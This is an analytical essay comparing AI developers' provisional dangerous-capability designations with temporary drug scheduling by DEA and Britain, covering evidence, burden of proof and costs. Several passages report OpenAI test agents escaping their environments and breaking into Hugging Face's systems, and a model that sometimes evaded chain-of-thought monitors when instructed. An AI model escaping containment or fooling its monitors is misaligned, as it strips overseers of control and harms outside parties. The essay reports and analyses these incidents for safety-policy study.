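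This time OpenAI reasoned more systematically. It studied past incidents that had caused severe harm in either of these ways and concluded that each had required proficiency in the same three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It then matched a benchmark to each skill and set a pass mark, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls a canary threshold.

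OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High. A model that fails any of them is not High, but one that passes them all may not be either, because the tests are easier than reality. For example, they cover only some kinds of software, and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

OpenAI had judged the preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but below High because it lacked the required consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests, although its scores on two of them were close to its predecessor's. OpenAI could not be certain that the new model had High capability, but it could no longer rule it out.

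Anyone who knows the pass marks and the scores can check whether this trigger has been met, whereas the reasoning for ChatGPT agent, "already on the verge, and now slightly better", depends on a general impression. Under both approaches, good test results never prove that a model is dangerous, so a developer can place a model in the category without having any test that would confirm it belongs there.

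Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company's blog post said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Altman's announcement did not make clear that the classification was provisional. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, which tested the model, describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" that the canary thresholds may trigger. The model completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's benchmark of longer operations.

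The designation brought safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, and enforcement that drew on intelligence about real attackers. Soon afterwards, OpenAI extended the safeguards for High cybersecurity capability to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them. By August, it was describing its recent models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at High, with no mention of precaution. As more capable models followed, it mattered less whether GPT-5.3-Codex had been High. In September, OpenAI still referred to it only as the first model it had "treated as" High.

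### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

In all the cases so far, the developer announced the precaution when it released the model. OpenAI announced the precaution for Astra almost four weeks before the model's release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

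Because a Critical designation requires safeguards during development too, OpenAI changed how its own staff could work with Astra. It introduced stricter isolation for tests, tighter limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent for risky actions, including during training and evaluation, and a security team could interrupt the model. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and to recommend security measures to outside testers. Internal activities that met the new requirements could continue, and the rest had to stop until they did.

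OpenAI also stopped some work that summer for a different reason. Shortly before the August announcement, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused certain training of its most advanced models, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its training systems. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

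Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had "hit the brakes" over what its own AI could do. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was erring on the side of caution. Constantin also noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped from their environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. The pause of 7 August can be credited to the framework, but the two-week training pause and the delay to the larger runs followed an actual failure of containment, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to incidents than to uncertainty.

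On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Two kinds of new evidence had changed its judgement. The first came from automated tests. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known security flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the tests it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

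The second kind was closer to the definition of Critical. In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. A test built on known flaws can't show this ability, however high the score. But the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples from these assessments cover only one browser and one operating system. The company must have relied partly on judgement, or on unpublished results, to get from "cannot rule out" to "meets".

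OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Confirmation that the model was in the most dangerous category did not delay the release further, because OpenAI had used the provisional period to prepare the safeguards and had concluded they were sufficient. Astra refused disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks more reliably than its predecessor, and it was stricter with accounts that OpenAI had flagged as higher risk. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access later.

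Other safeguards addressed the possibility that the model might take harmful actions without being asked. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and the monitors can stop a task automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that some of this monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. The monitoring was therefore becoming harder to rely on, and the usefulness of a Critical classification depends on the safeguards that come with it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined than its predecessor to break safety rules, and its tests suggested that it was less inclined to do so.

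### Google DeepMind's alerts, and a precaution that proved unnecessary

Google's clearest precautionary case is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and it dates from 1 August 2025. Google ran its full set of tests on the model because it differed so much from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios to reach the alert threshold. Google needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), which at the time meant significantly helping someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

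While it studied the question, Google released the model with additional safeguards, including measures to block dangerous answers, several layers of monitoring for serious misuse, and limits on abusive accounts. Google tested the safeguards against attempts to bypass them and wrote an internal safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards dealt with the risks it had identified. It did not have to change its protection of the model's weights, which already met the level its framework required for that CCL.

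By November 2025, Google had stated in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that later analysis confirmed that Deep Think did not reach the CCL. Deep Think's is the only precautionary designation described here that a developer later publicly found to have been unnecessary on capability grounds. Google DeepMind still kept safeguards against CBRN risks, although Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the CBRN alert threshold under a framework that Google had revised in the meantime.

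In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to reach the alert threshold, followed by Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Each time, Google concluded that the model was below the CCL and kept safeguards in place. *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms, records the same classification for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These classifications are milder than strictly precautionary designations, because Google had ruled out that the models had reached the CCL and took precautions because they were close to it.

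The two-stage arrangement gives Google a formal way to prepare for a danger it does not believe has arrived, which a drug agency lacks. It also gives the company more discretion, because a response plan can take many forms. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomed the new tracked levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has since assessed that model against both critical and tracked levels for CBRN weapons.

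### Developers without a known precautionary designation

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 developers with published policies of this kind. The designations above come from three of them, so having a policy does not mean that a developer will use it to designate a model as a precaution.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, appears to work differently. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company describes an assessment of dual-use capabilities, those with both legitimate and harmful uses, under its own framework. The assessment covers CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and xAI presents it as a set of evaluation methods and results for each risk. A developer can add safeguards on the basis of such results without ever placing a model in a category. Users may be just as well protected, but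 there is then no provisional classification for the developer to confirm or withdraw later. It is less clear whether xAI has a rule for models whose results are ambiguous.

### The designations compared

The table includes Gemini 3 Pro as an example of an alert without a precautionary designation.

| Model | Date | Developer's wording | What followed | Was the question later settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
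| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | "could not rule out the need for" ASL-3 | Release under ASL-3 | Open at release; Anthropic kept the right to return the model to ASL-2 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | No "definitive evidence" of High in biology | Release with safeguards for High | Not by February 2026, when OpenAI was still "treating" new models as High |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | "More evaluation needed" to determine whether it had reached the CBRN level | Release with additional safeguards | Yes, by November 2025: below the level |
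| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Cybersecurity alert threshold met, "CCL not reached" | Existing safeguards continued | Google had ruled out the higher level before release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | "cannot rule out the possibility" of High in cybersecurity | Release with safeguards for High | Not for this model; OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High |
| Astra | 7 August 2026 | "cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | Some internal work paused, stricter security and monitoring, release on 3 September | Yes, on 1 September 2026: Critical |

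## How much evidence is enough

Drug agencies and AI developers put the burden of proof on opposite sides, so inconclusive evidence would leave a drug on sale but put a model under restrictions.

### The three factors

To control a substance permanently, the Attorney General needs what the U.S. Code calls "substantial evidence" of its potential for abuse. In American administrative law, that means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which can be less than proof that it is more likely than not. A temporary order requires a finding that it is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard. Before making that finding, DEA must consider three of the eight ordinary factors:

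- the history and current pattern of abuse, such as where the substance came from, how sellers market it and how people take it;
- the scope, duration and significance of the abuse, meaning how far it has spread, for how long and how much it matters;
- the risk to public health, if any, which in practice means poisonings and deaths.

DEA must also take account of any sign of actual abuse, of diversion from legitimate channels, and of clandestine import, manufacture or distribution.

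The test for temporary scheduling leaves out the substance's potential for abuse, its pharmacology, the state of scientific knowledge, the risk of dependence, and whether it is an ingredient of an already controlled drug. Most of these concern what the substance does in the body, which takes laboratory work to establish. Police, hospitals and coroners routinely produce evidence on the three factors that remain, so DEA can build a case without commissioning research. But a new drug can do harm for some time without appearing in their records if laboratories do not yet test for it.

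### What one file contained

In its December 2023 order on MDMB-4en-PINACA and five other synthetic cannabinoids, DEA summarised its evidence on each substance, including reports from state and local forensic laboratories that analyse seized drugs.

| Substance | Detections in the United States | Harm described in the order |
|---|---|---|
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 9,566 laboratory reports since 2019 | A group of overdoses in Massachusetts; 25 forensic cases, 16 of them post-mortem |
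| MMB-FUBICA | 397 laboratory reports since 2016 | No specific cases |
| 4F-MDMB-BUTICA | 385 laboratory reports since 2020 | Deaths mentioned without details |
| 5F-EDMB-PICA | 106 laboratory reports since 2020 | No specific cases |
| CUMYL-PEGACLONE | Two border seizures, in 2018 and 2021 | Six deaths in Germany and five in Australia; two teenagers in France who had seizures and collapsed |
| ADB-4en-PINACA | Seized by police, no count given | No specific cases |

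DEA made a single finding of imminent hazard for all six substances, although the evidence on MDMB-4en-PINACA was far stronger than the evidence on the other five. DEA described no deaths or hospital cases for three of the substances. It relied on drug seizures and on the resemblance of these three to cannabinoids already known to be harmful. The argument from resemblance is pharmacological, and the law doesn't require pharmacological evidence for a temporary order.

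The deaths are also weaker evidence than they appear from the count. DEA acknowledged that the German cases had several possible causes besides the drug, and that alcohol and heart disease were relevant in most of the Australian ones. It noted that police data are not direct evidence of abuse, though abuse can be inferred from them. It wrote that the toxicity and safety of the six substances "have not been studied", and predicted that they would cause addiction and withdrawal based on the effects of similar drugs.

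DEA took its laboratory counts from the national database on 16 March 2022, when laboratories were still submitting results for 2021, and used them almost 21 months later to show that a hazard was imminent. The missing results probably made the evidence look weaker than it was, but nobody could tell from the old counts whether use was rising or falling by the end of 2023.

An earlier case came much closer to the ordinary meaning of an imminent hazard. In its order on the synthetic cannabinoid MAB-CHMINACA in the Federal Register (2016), DEA cited 125 people who had gone to emergency facilities in Louisiana in October 2014, 451 laboratory reports from the nine months after the drug first appeared, and at least four deaths attributed to it. DEA also relied on some inference. Poison centres had received 1,512 calls about synthetic cannabinoids in April 2015, and DEA thought it likely that many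 involved this compound. Still, it had a sudden group of poisonings linked to a named drug, while for CUMYL-PEGACLONE it had two seizures and some deaths abroad. Both cases met the same legal test, so an outsider who knows only that a drug is under temporary control can't tell how strong the evidence was.

The permanent rule on MDMB-4en-PINACA filled some of these gaps. DEA could now cite laboratory studies showing that the drug fully activates the main cannabinoid receptor in the brain. It could also cite experiments in which animals trained to recognise the effects of THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis, responded to the new drug in the same way. But nobody had investigated the drug as a medicine, so its safety under medical supervision was unknown. DEA counted this as a lack of accepted safety, which is one of the requirements for Schedule I. On that point, the burden of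 proof in drug law resembles the one Anthropic set itself, because missing evidence counts against the substance. Unlike Anthropic, DEA must also make a positive finding about abuse.

Britain treats a shortage of evidence as a reason to choose a temporary order. According to ACMD's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for using evidence* (2024), such an order is suitable when the evidence is insufficient and a full assessment would take too long, given the risk of leaving the drug under weaker controls. In a full assessment, the council considers a long list of possible harms, from seizures to the loss of a home, and describes them in words. The council found no evidence that scoring them would be more meaningful. A temporary order still requires some sign that the drug could cause harm, so the British test falls between DEA's and the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4.

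### Why "we cannot rule it out" reverses the burden

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The DEA bears that burden when it seeks a temporary scheduling order, but at Anthropic it fell on whoever wanted to release a model with the lighter safeguards.

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests and rule-in tests. A rule-out test works like OpenAI's canary thresholds, in that failing it shows that a model is below the threshold, but passing it does not show that the model is above. A rule-in test is much harder, and passing it is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests usually require trials with people, which makes them slow and expensive. In 2025 Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests, which work well only while models are weak enough to fail them.

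The best-known evidence on Claude Opus 4 comes from a trial that gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average scores were 25 per cent for the control group, 42 per cent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 per cent for the group with Opus 4.

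Anthropic expressed uplift as a group's score divided by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Its threat analysis suggested that a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more added significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

That caution was reasonable for such a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of 2.8. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both the control and Opus 4 averages, so a shift of 2.5 points would not have been surprising.

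No model could have reached the upper line, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25 per cent and even perfect plans would have scored only four times that. A model also could not have met Anthropic's alternative criterion, a gain of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore have cleared a model but could not have shown, by Anthropic's own criteria, that one was dangerous.

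Other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. The model beat human experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, below Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor. For two long computer-based tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50 per cent would clear a model and one above 80 per cent would count as evidence of danger. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one task and 72 per cent on the other.

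Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the same two tasks, so neither result cleared the threshold for ruling out the danger. Anthropic still left the model at ASL-2, relying on Deloitte's assessment and the lower trial score, which came from an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. The company therefore made an overall judgement rather than requiring the model to clear every test, which gave it room to reach either answer for a model with middling scores.

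OpenAI apparently had less evidence of this kind for ChatGPT agent. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July tally by a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI. OpenAI designated the system that month without definitive evidence. A controlled trial with novices is the most direct way to look for such evidence, but the precautionary approach allowed the company to act without waiting for one.

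OpenAI later used firmer language about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology, reporting that its evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". Like DEA's findings, this is a positive finding, although it depends on how well the evaluations represent real danger.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Soon after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) took up that problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Someone can write a good plan and still lack the practical skill to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study with complete beginners, therefore distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in a working laboratory.

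In 2024, Anthropic ran its own pilot with eight people and basic laboratory procedures. According to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the pilot showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. Even the participants who had only the internet succeeded, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

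*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group used only the internet, and the other also used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers enabled. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and worked without human guidance on tasks that represented parts of a sensitive kind of virology work. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

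Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

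The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks, which they had not originally planned to do, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish. A developer could accurately cite the similar completion rates to justify relaxing its safeguards, or the upper end of the range to justify keeping them.

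*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of the same generation, but on work done entirely at a computer. The study compared novices with and without access to models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts, who had used the internet but no models, on three of the four sets that both groups attempted.

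The two results are compatible if models supply knowledge much better than manual skill. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits that explanation. The danger would then depend on whether attackers mainly lack knowledge or manual skill, and the specialists Anthropic surveyed disagreed about that. Most considered hands-on knowledge important, while some thought people overstated it as a barrier.

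Both studies may also underestimate what more skilful users could do. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues cautioned that their results might not be a good estimate of the worst case.

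### The "zone of ambiguity"

Six days after the date on that paper, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had expected its thresholds to be clearer. Its models now passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". The laboratory trial had not resolved it, partly because developers release more powerful models before such studies finish.

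The trial itself shows how quickly this happens. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out during its eight weeks, and the researchers gave them to participants partway through. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, so its first readers were learning what novices could do with the previous summer's models.

Drug agencies have an easier time here because a molecule does not change. A receptor study of MDMB-4en-PINACA remains valid for as long as anyone sells the drug, so the evidence accumulates. Only some of the evidence about an AI model applies to its successor. If a model gives dangerous help, a more capable successor probably will too, unless its safeguards are better. But if a model does not give such help, that shows little about its successor, so a developer held to a rule-out standard must gather new evidence of safety for each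 model.

Anthropic also described a political problem. Its doubts were enough for it to apply ASL-3 to its own models, but they made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. These positions are consistent, because a more burdensome measure can require more evidence.

### When restriction is worth its cost

A simple rule makes this precise. Restrict when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* is the harm that the safeguards would avert if it has, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards. The formula given earlier, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*), counted the cost of restriction only when the thing restricted was harmless. A developer pays for classifiers and security whether or not the model is dangerous, so here *C* applies in both cases and the break-even probability is *C* / *H*. The two formulas give nearly the same answer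 when *H* is much larger than *C*.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. If it has, releasing it without safeguards would create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing $500 billion, an expected loss of $500 million a year. The safeguards would prevent 60 per cent of that loss, so *H* is $300 million a year. They would cost $20 million a year in computing, staff and blocked legitimate work. Since *p* × *H* is $90 million a year, the developer should apply them. It should do so at any probability above 20/300, or about 6.7 per cent.

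The table changes parts of the example, with amounts in millions of invented dollars a year.

| Case | *p* | *H* | *C* | *p* × *H* | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 300 | 20 | 90 | Yes |
| New tests make danger unlikely | 5% | 300 | 20 | 15 | No |
| The safeguards prevent only 10% of the harm | 30% | 50 | 20 | 15 | No |
| The developer withholds the model, preventing all the harm | 30% | 500 | 400 | 150 | No |
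| The chance of disaster is one in ten thousand | 30% | 30 | 20 | 9 | No |

More evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. In the starting case, a trial that might lower *p* from 30 to 20 per cent would not affect whether to apply the safeguards. Evidence is sufficient, in this sense, when no study that could finish in time would move *p* across the break-even point. By this standard, Anthropic's evidence could be sufficient for ASL-3, which the company implemented at what it called reasonable cost, but fall far short of justifying a halt to development.

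For drugs, *C* includes prison sentences and obstacles to research, and much of it falls on people who had no say in the decision. DEA can't reduce *C* when the evidence is weak, because the law allows temporary placement only in Schedule I. A higher *C* calls for a higher probability of harm, which is a good reason to make DEA find a hazard before it acts. It is also a reason to be uneasy about the parts of the 2023 order that rest on little evidence, since two border seizures led to the same controls as thousands of laboratory reports.

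The rule is much less useful when nobody can estimate *H*. In the last row of the table, a tenfold change in the chance of disaster reverses the decision, and experts on rare catastrophes could easily differ by that much. The arithmetic can't settle such a disagreement, but the parties can use it to find the source. For example, two people who both accept *p* = 30 per cent may disagree about attackers rather than about the model.

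### What a run of failures proves

Testers often report that nobody succeeded. Suppose *n* independent attempts all fail, and let *q* be the true chance of success on each. The probability of that result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *q* is the largest value for which this probability is still at least 5 per cent. It is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 5 per cent after 60 failures and about 1 per cent after 300.

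A small trial in which everyone fails is therefore only weak evidence that similar people would also fail. Anthropic reported that every participant in its planning trial made critical mistakes. For a group of ten, that result is compatible with as many as one in four similar people avoiding such mistakes. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 per cent, but it slightly overstates the bound when *n* is small, and the exact figure is 26 per cent.

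The *p* in the decision rule is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. This bound cannot be used as *p*, because it is only an upper limit on how often attempts succeed under the conditions of the test. If enough people tried, a model could cross the threshold while helping only one attempt in fifty to succeed. To calculate *p* from the test results, the developer needs two estimates: how likely it thought the model was to be dangerous before the test, and how often attempts using a dangerous model would be expected to succeed.

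The invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a model above the threshold would succeed on 2 per cent of attempts, and a model below it never would. The developer starts with *p* = 30 per cent and observes 60 failures. A dangerous model would produce such a run with probability 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30. By Bayes' theorem, the new value is

*p* = (0.3 × 0.30) / (0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 11 per cent.

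This value of *p* is above the break-even point of 6.7 per cent, so the safeguards should stay. A developer who used the 5 per cent bound as *p* would remove them. Bringing *p* below the break-even point would take 89 failures in a row, or about twice as many if a dangerous model succeeded on only 1 per cent of attempts. The calculation also assumes that the testers are as capable and persistent as real attackers. If they are not, they may fail many times in a row even when the model is dangerous.

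### Whether a rule-out standard restricts everything

Nobody can prove that a capable general-purpose model is harmless, so critics can object that every model will eventually be designated under a rule-out standard. The designation would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The same standard applied to drugs would ban every new molecule until someone had paid to study it, which is roughly what New Zealand did to psychoactive products in 2013.

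Under this standard, developers still found some restrictions unnecessary in 2025. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, and it ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4 after the model fell well short on most of the relevant tasks in testing. Google also cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after further analysis. A developer can rule out a capability without proving that harm is impossible, as long as "rule out" means bringing *p* below a break-even point rather than to zero. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" allows that reading, but Anthropic attaches no number to it, so outsiders can't check how much doubt the company would tolerate.

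The objection has become stronger since then. Once models pass nearly all the quick tests, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2026, the standard will restrict almost every leading model at the thresholds in question. That may still be the right result if the safeguards impose a small burden compared with the harm they prevent. But they then work like seat belts, which carmakers fit to every car without predicting which ones will crash. A developer could apply these safeguards to all its leading models and focus its testing on the next threshold, where the safeguards are more burdensome and the answer is still in doubt.

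## What a provisional classification imposes, and on whom

Once DEA issues a temporary order in the United States, handling the substance outside federally approved research is a federal crime, just as it would be under a permanent listing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026). British temporary orders don't criminalize possession for personal use. AI developers can't punish anyone, but users spend time and effort dealing with their safeguards.

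### Prison terms and possession

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts A* makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" make or distribute a controlled substance, or to possess it with intent to distribute. For most Schedule I drugs, a first offence carries up to 20 years in prison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), a first offence usually has no minimum sentence, but repeat offences and those that lead to death or serious injury do. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Used Federal Drug Statutes* lists simple possession as a misdemeanour with a one-year maximum, which earlier drug convictions can raise.

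Britain first used its temporary power in 2012, against methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine. The UK government's *First 'legal high' banned under new power* warned suppliers that they faced up to 14 years in prison and an unlimited fine. Simple possession was not an offence, but police could search or detain anyone they suspected of having the drug and seize it.

This difference matters most if the classification turns out to be wrong, because a government can lift a ban but can't undo time someone has already spent in prison. Under the American rule, the people at risk include users, who probably outnumber sellers and often don't know what they have. DEA's March 2026 order on the sedative bromazolam describes three young adults who took it believing it was alprazolam, a common prescription drug.

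Congress has considered a bill, the SAFE Act, that would allow courts to resentence people convicted of offenses involving a fentanyl-related substance that the government later moved to a lower schedule or removed from control. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025, has no such provision.

The British rule limits the damage from a mistake, but someone who supplied a wrongly classified drug could still go to prison for years. Suppliers have a commercial reason to follow changes in the law and can stop selling, but a user may never hear that the law has changed.

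### Registration and research

DEA's bromazolam order took effect on the day of publication. From then on, anyone who studied, taught with or chemically analysed the drug needed a DEA registration for it and had to meet Schedule I rules on security and records. Researchers without a registration had to stop until DEA approved one. Anyone unable or unwilling to get one had to surrender their stocks. A researcher already working on bromazolam and registered for another Schedule I substance could continue if they applied to add the drug within 90 days.

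Alex Kwan, a biomedical engineer at Cornell University who studies the psychedelic psilocybin, says licence approval can take up to a year. In The Transmitter's *What Trump's psychedelics executive order means for basic neuroscience*, he and the neuroscientist Shawn Lockery describe colleagues who want to study psychedelics but find the licensing process intimidating. In March 2026 about 900 researchers had a licence for Schedule I drugs, compared with nearly 8,700 for Schedules II to V. Licensing can't explain the whole gap, because Schedules II to V contain drugs that doctors prescribe, which more scientists have reason to study.

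The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) also made registration easier by creating a faster route for research funded by the federal departments of health, defence or veterans' affairs, and for authorised tests on people. Scientists on this route send DEA a notice. Those who already have a Schedule I or II research registration can begin within 30 days. For others, DEA has 45 days from receiving the required information to approve the registration or start proceedings to refuse it. The law also created the 90-day rule that appears in the bromazolam order.

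These deadlines apply to DEA but not to universities, whose own approvals can take months. Kwan gave his estimate about nine months after the law took effect, so either the faster route had changed little for scientists like him or he was thinking of the older process.

### The dispute over DOI and DOC

DEA's proposal to place DOI and DOC in Schedule I shows how that classification can affect a laboratory. DEA used ordinary rulemaking, but a temporary order would impose the same controls on research.

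Both compounds are psychedelics that activate serotonin receptors in the brain. Neither is on a federal schedule, so scientists can use them to study how psychedelics work without a Schedule I licence, which Kwan called "a bit of a loophole." In 2022, DEA withdrew its first attempt to schedule them, according to DoubleBlind, a magazine about psychedelics. DEA tried again in December 2023, and SSDP and the researcher Raul Ramos were among those who asked for a hearing.

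SSDP's *Joint Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) argued that DEA had not shown that the compounds met the criteria for Schedule I. DEA must consider a drug's risk to public health, and the filing asked the judge to also weigh its benefits to public health, including what scientists could learn from it about the brain and body. Both sides agreed that the medical literature contained no record of anyone taking DOI and no reports of deaths or distress from it.

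Eight of the nine witnesses for SSDP and Ramos testified about harm to research. At the November 2024 hearing, Ramos said his laboratory had no Schedule I registration and would need about a year to get one. He had two years of work and funding left. Another scientist, who used DOI in zebrafish experiments, expected to wait at least a year. DEA's own expert, pharmacologist Theresa Carbonaro, first testified that the agency could process an application in as little as three months, but later said it could take a year. She largely agreed with the other witnesses about the effects on research, which makes their evidence more convincing than if it had come only from people with projects to protect.

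In *Recommended Rulings, Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Decision*, administrative law judge Soeffing (2025) recommended Schedule I even though he found that scheduling DOI would damage current research, particularly the work of Ramos and the zebrafish scientist. He considered the harm to future research somewhat speculative, and he had heard no specific evidence of harm from scheduling DOC.

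However, he concluded that the law did not allow him to consider harm to research, which is not among the statutory factors. In *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987), a federal appeals court had held that Congress had already weighed that harm for every drug that meets the Schedule I criteria. For DOC, Soeffing also cited U.S. treaty obligations, since the UN had voted in 2020 to control that compound.

On this reading, the rule for restricting a drug doesn't count the loss to research, so DEA can't leave a drug off the schedule on the grounds that the evidence against it is weak and its value to laboratories is great. The medical criteria are also partly circular. Soeffing found that neither compound had an accepted medical use because nobody had run a clinical trial of it, and Schedule I would make such trials harder to start.

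DEA had not scheduled either compound by late April 2026, according to The Transmitter, and it listed no rule on them among its new documents between early June and early December. The delay may have given Ramos the two years he needed. But DEA could still issue a rule, so anyone planning a longer project with DOI has to allow for losing access partway through.

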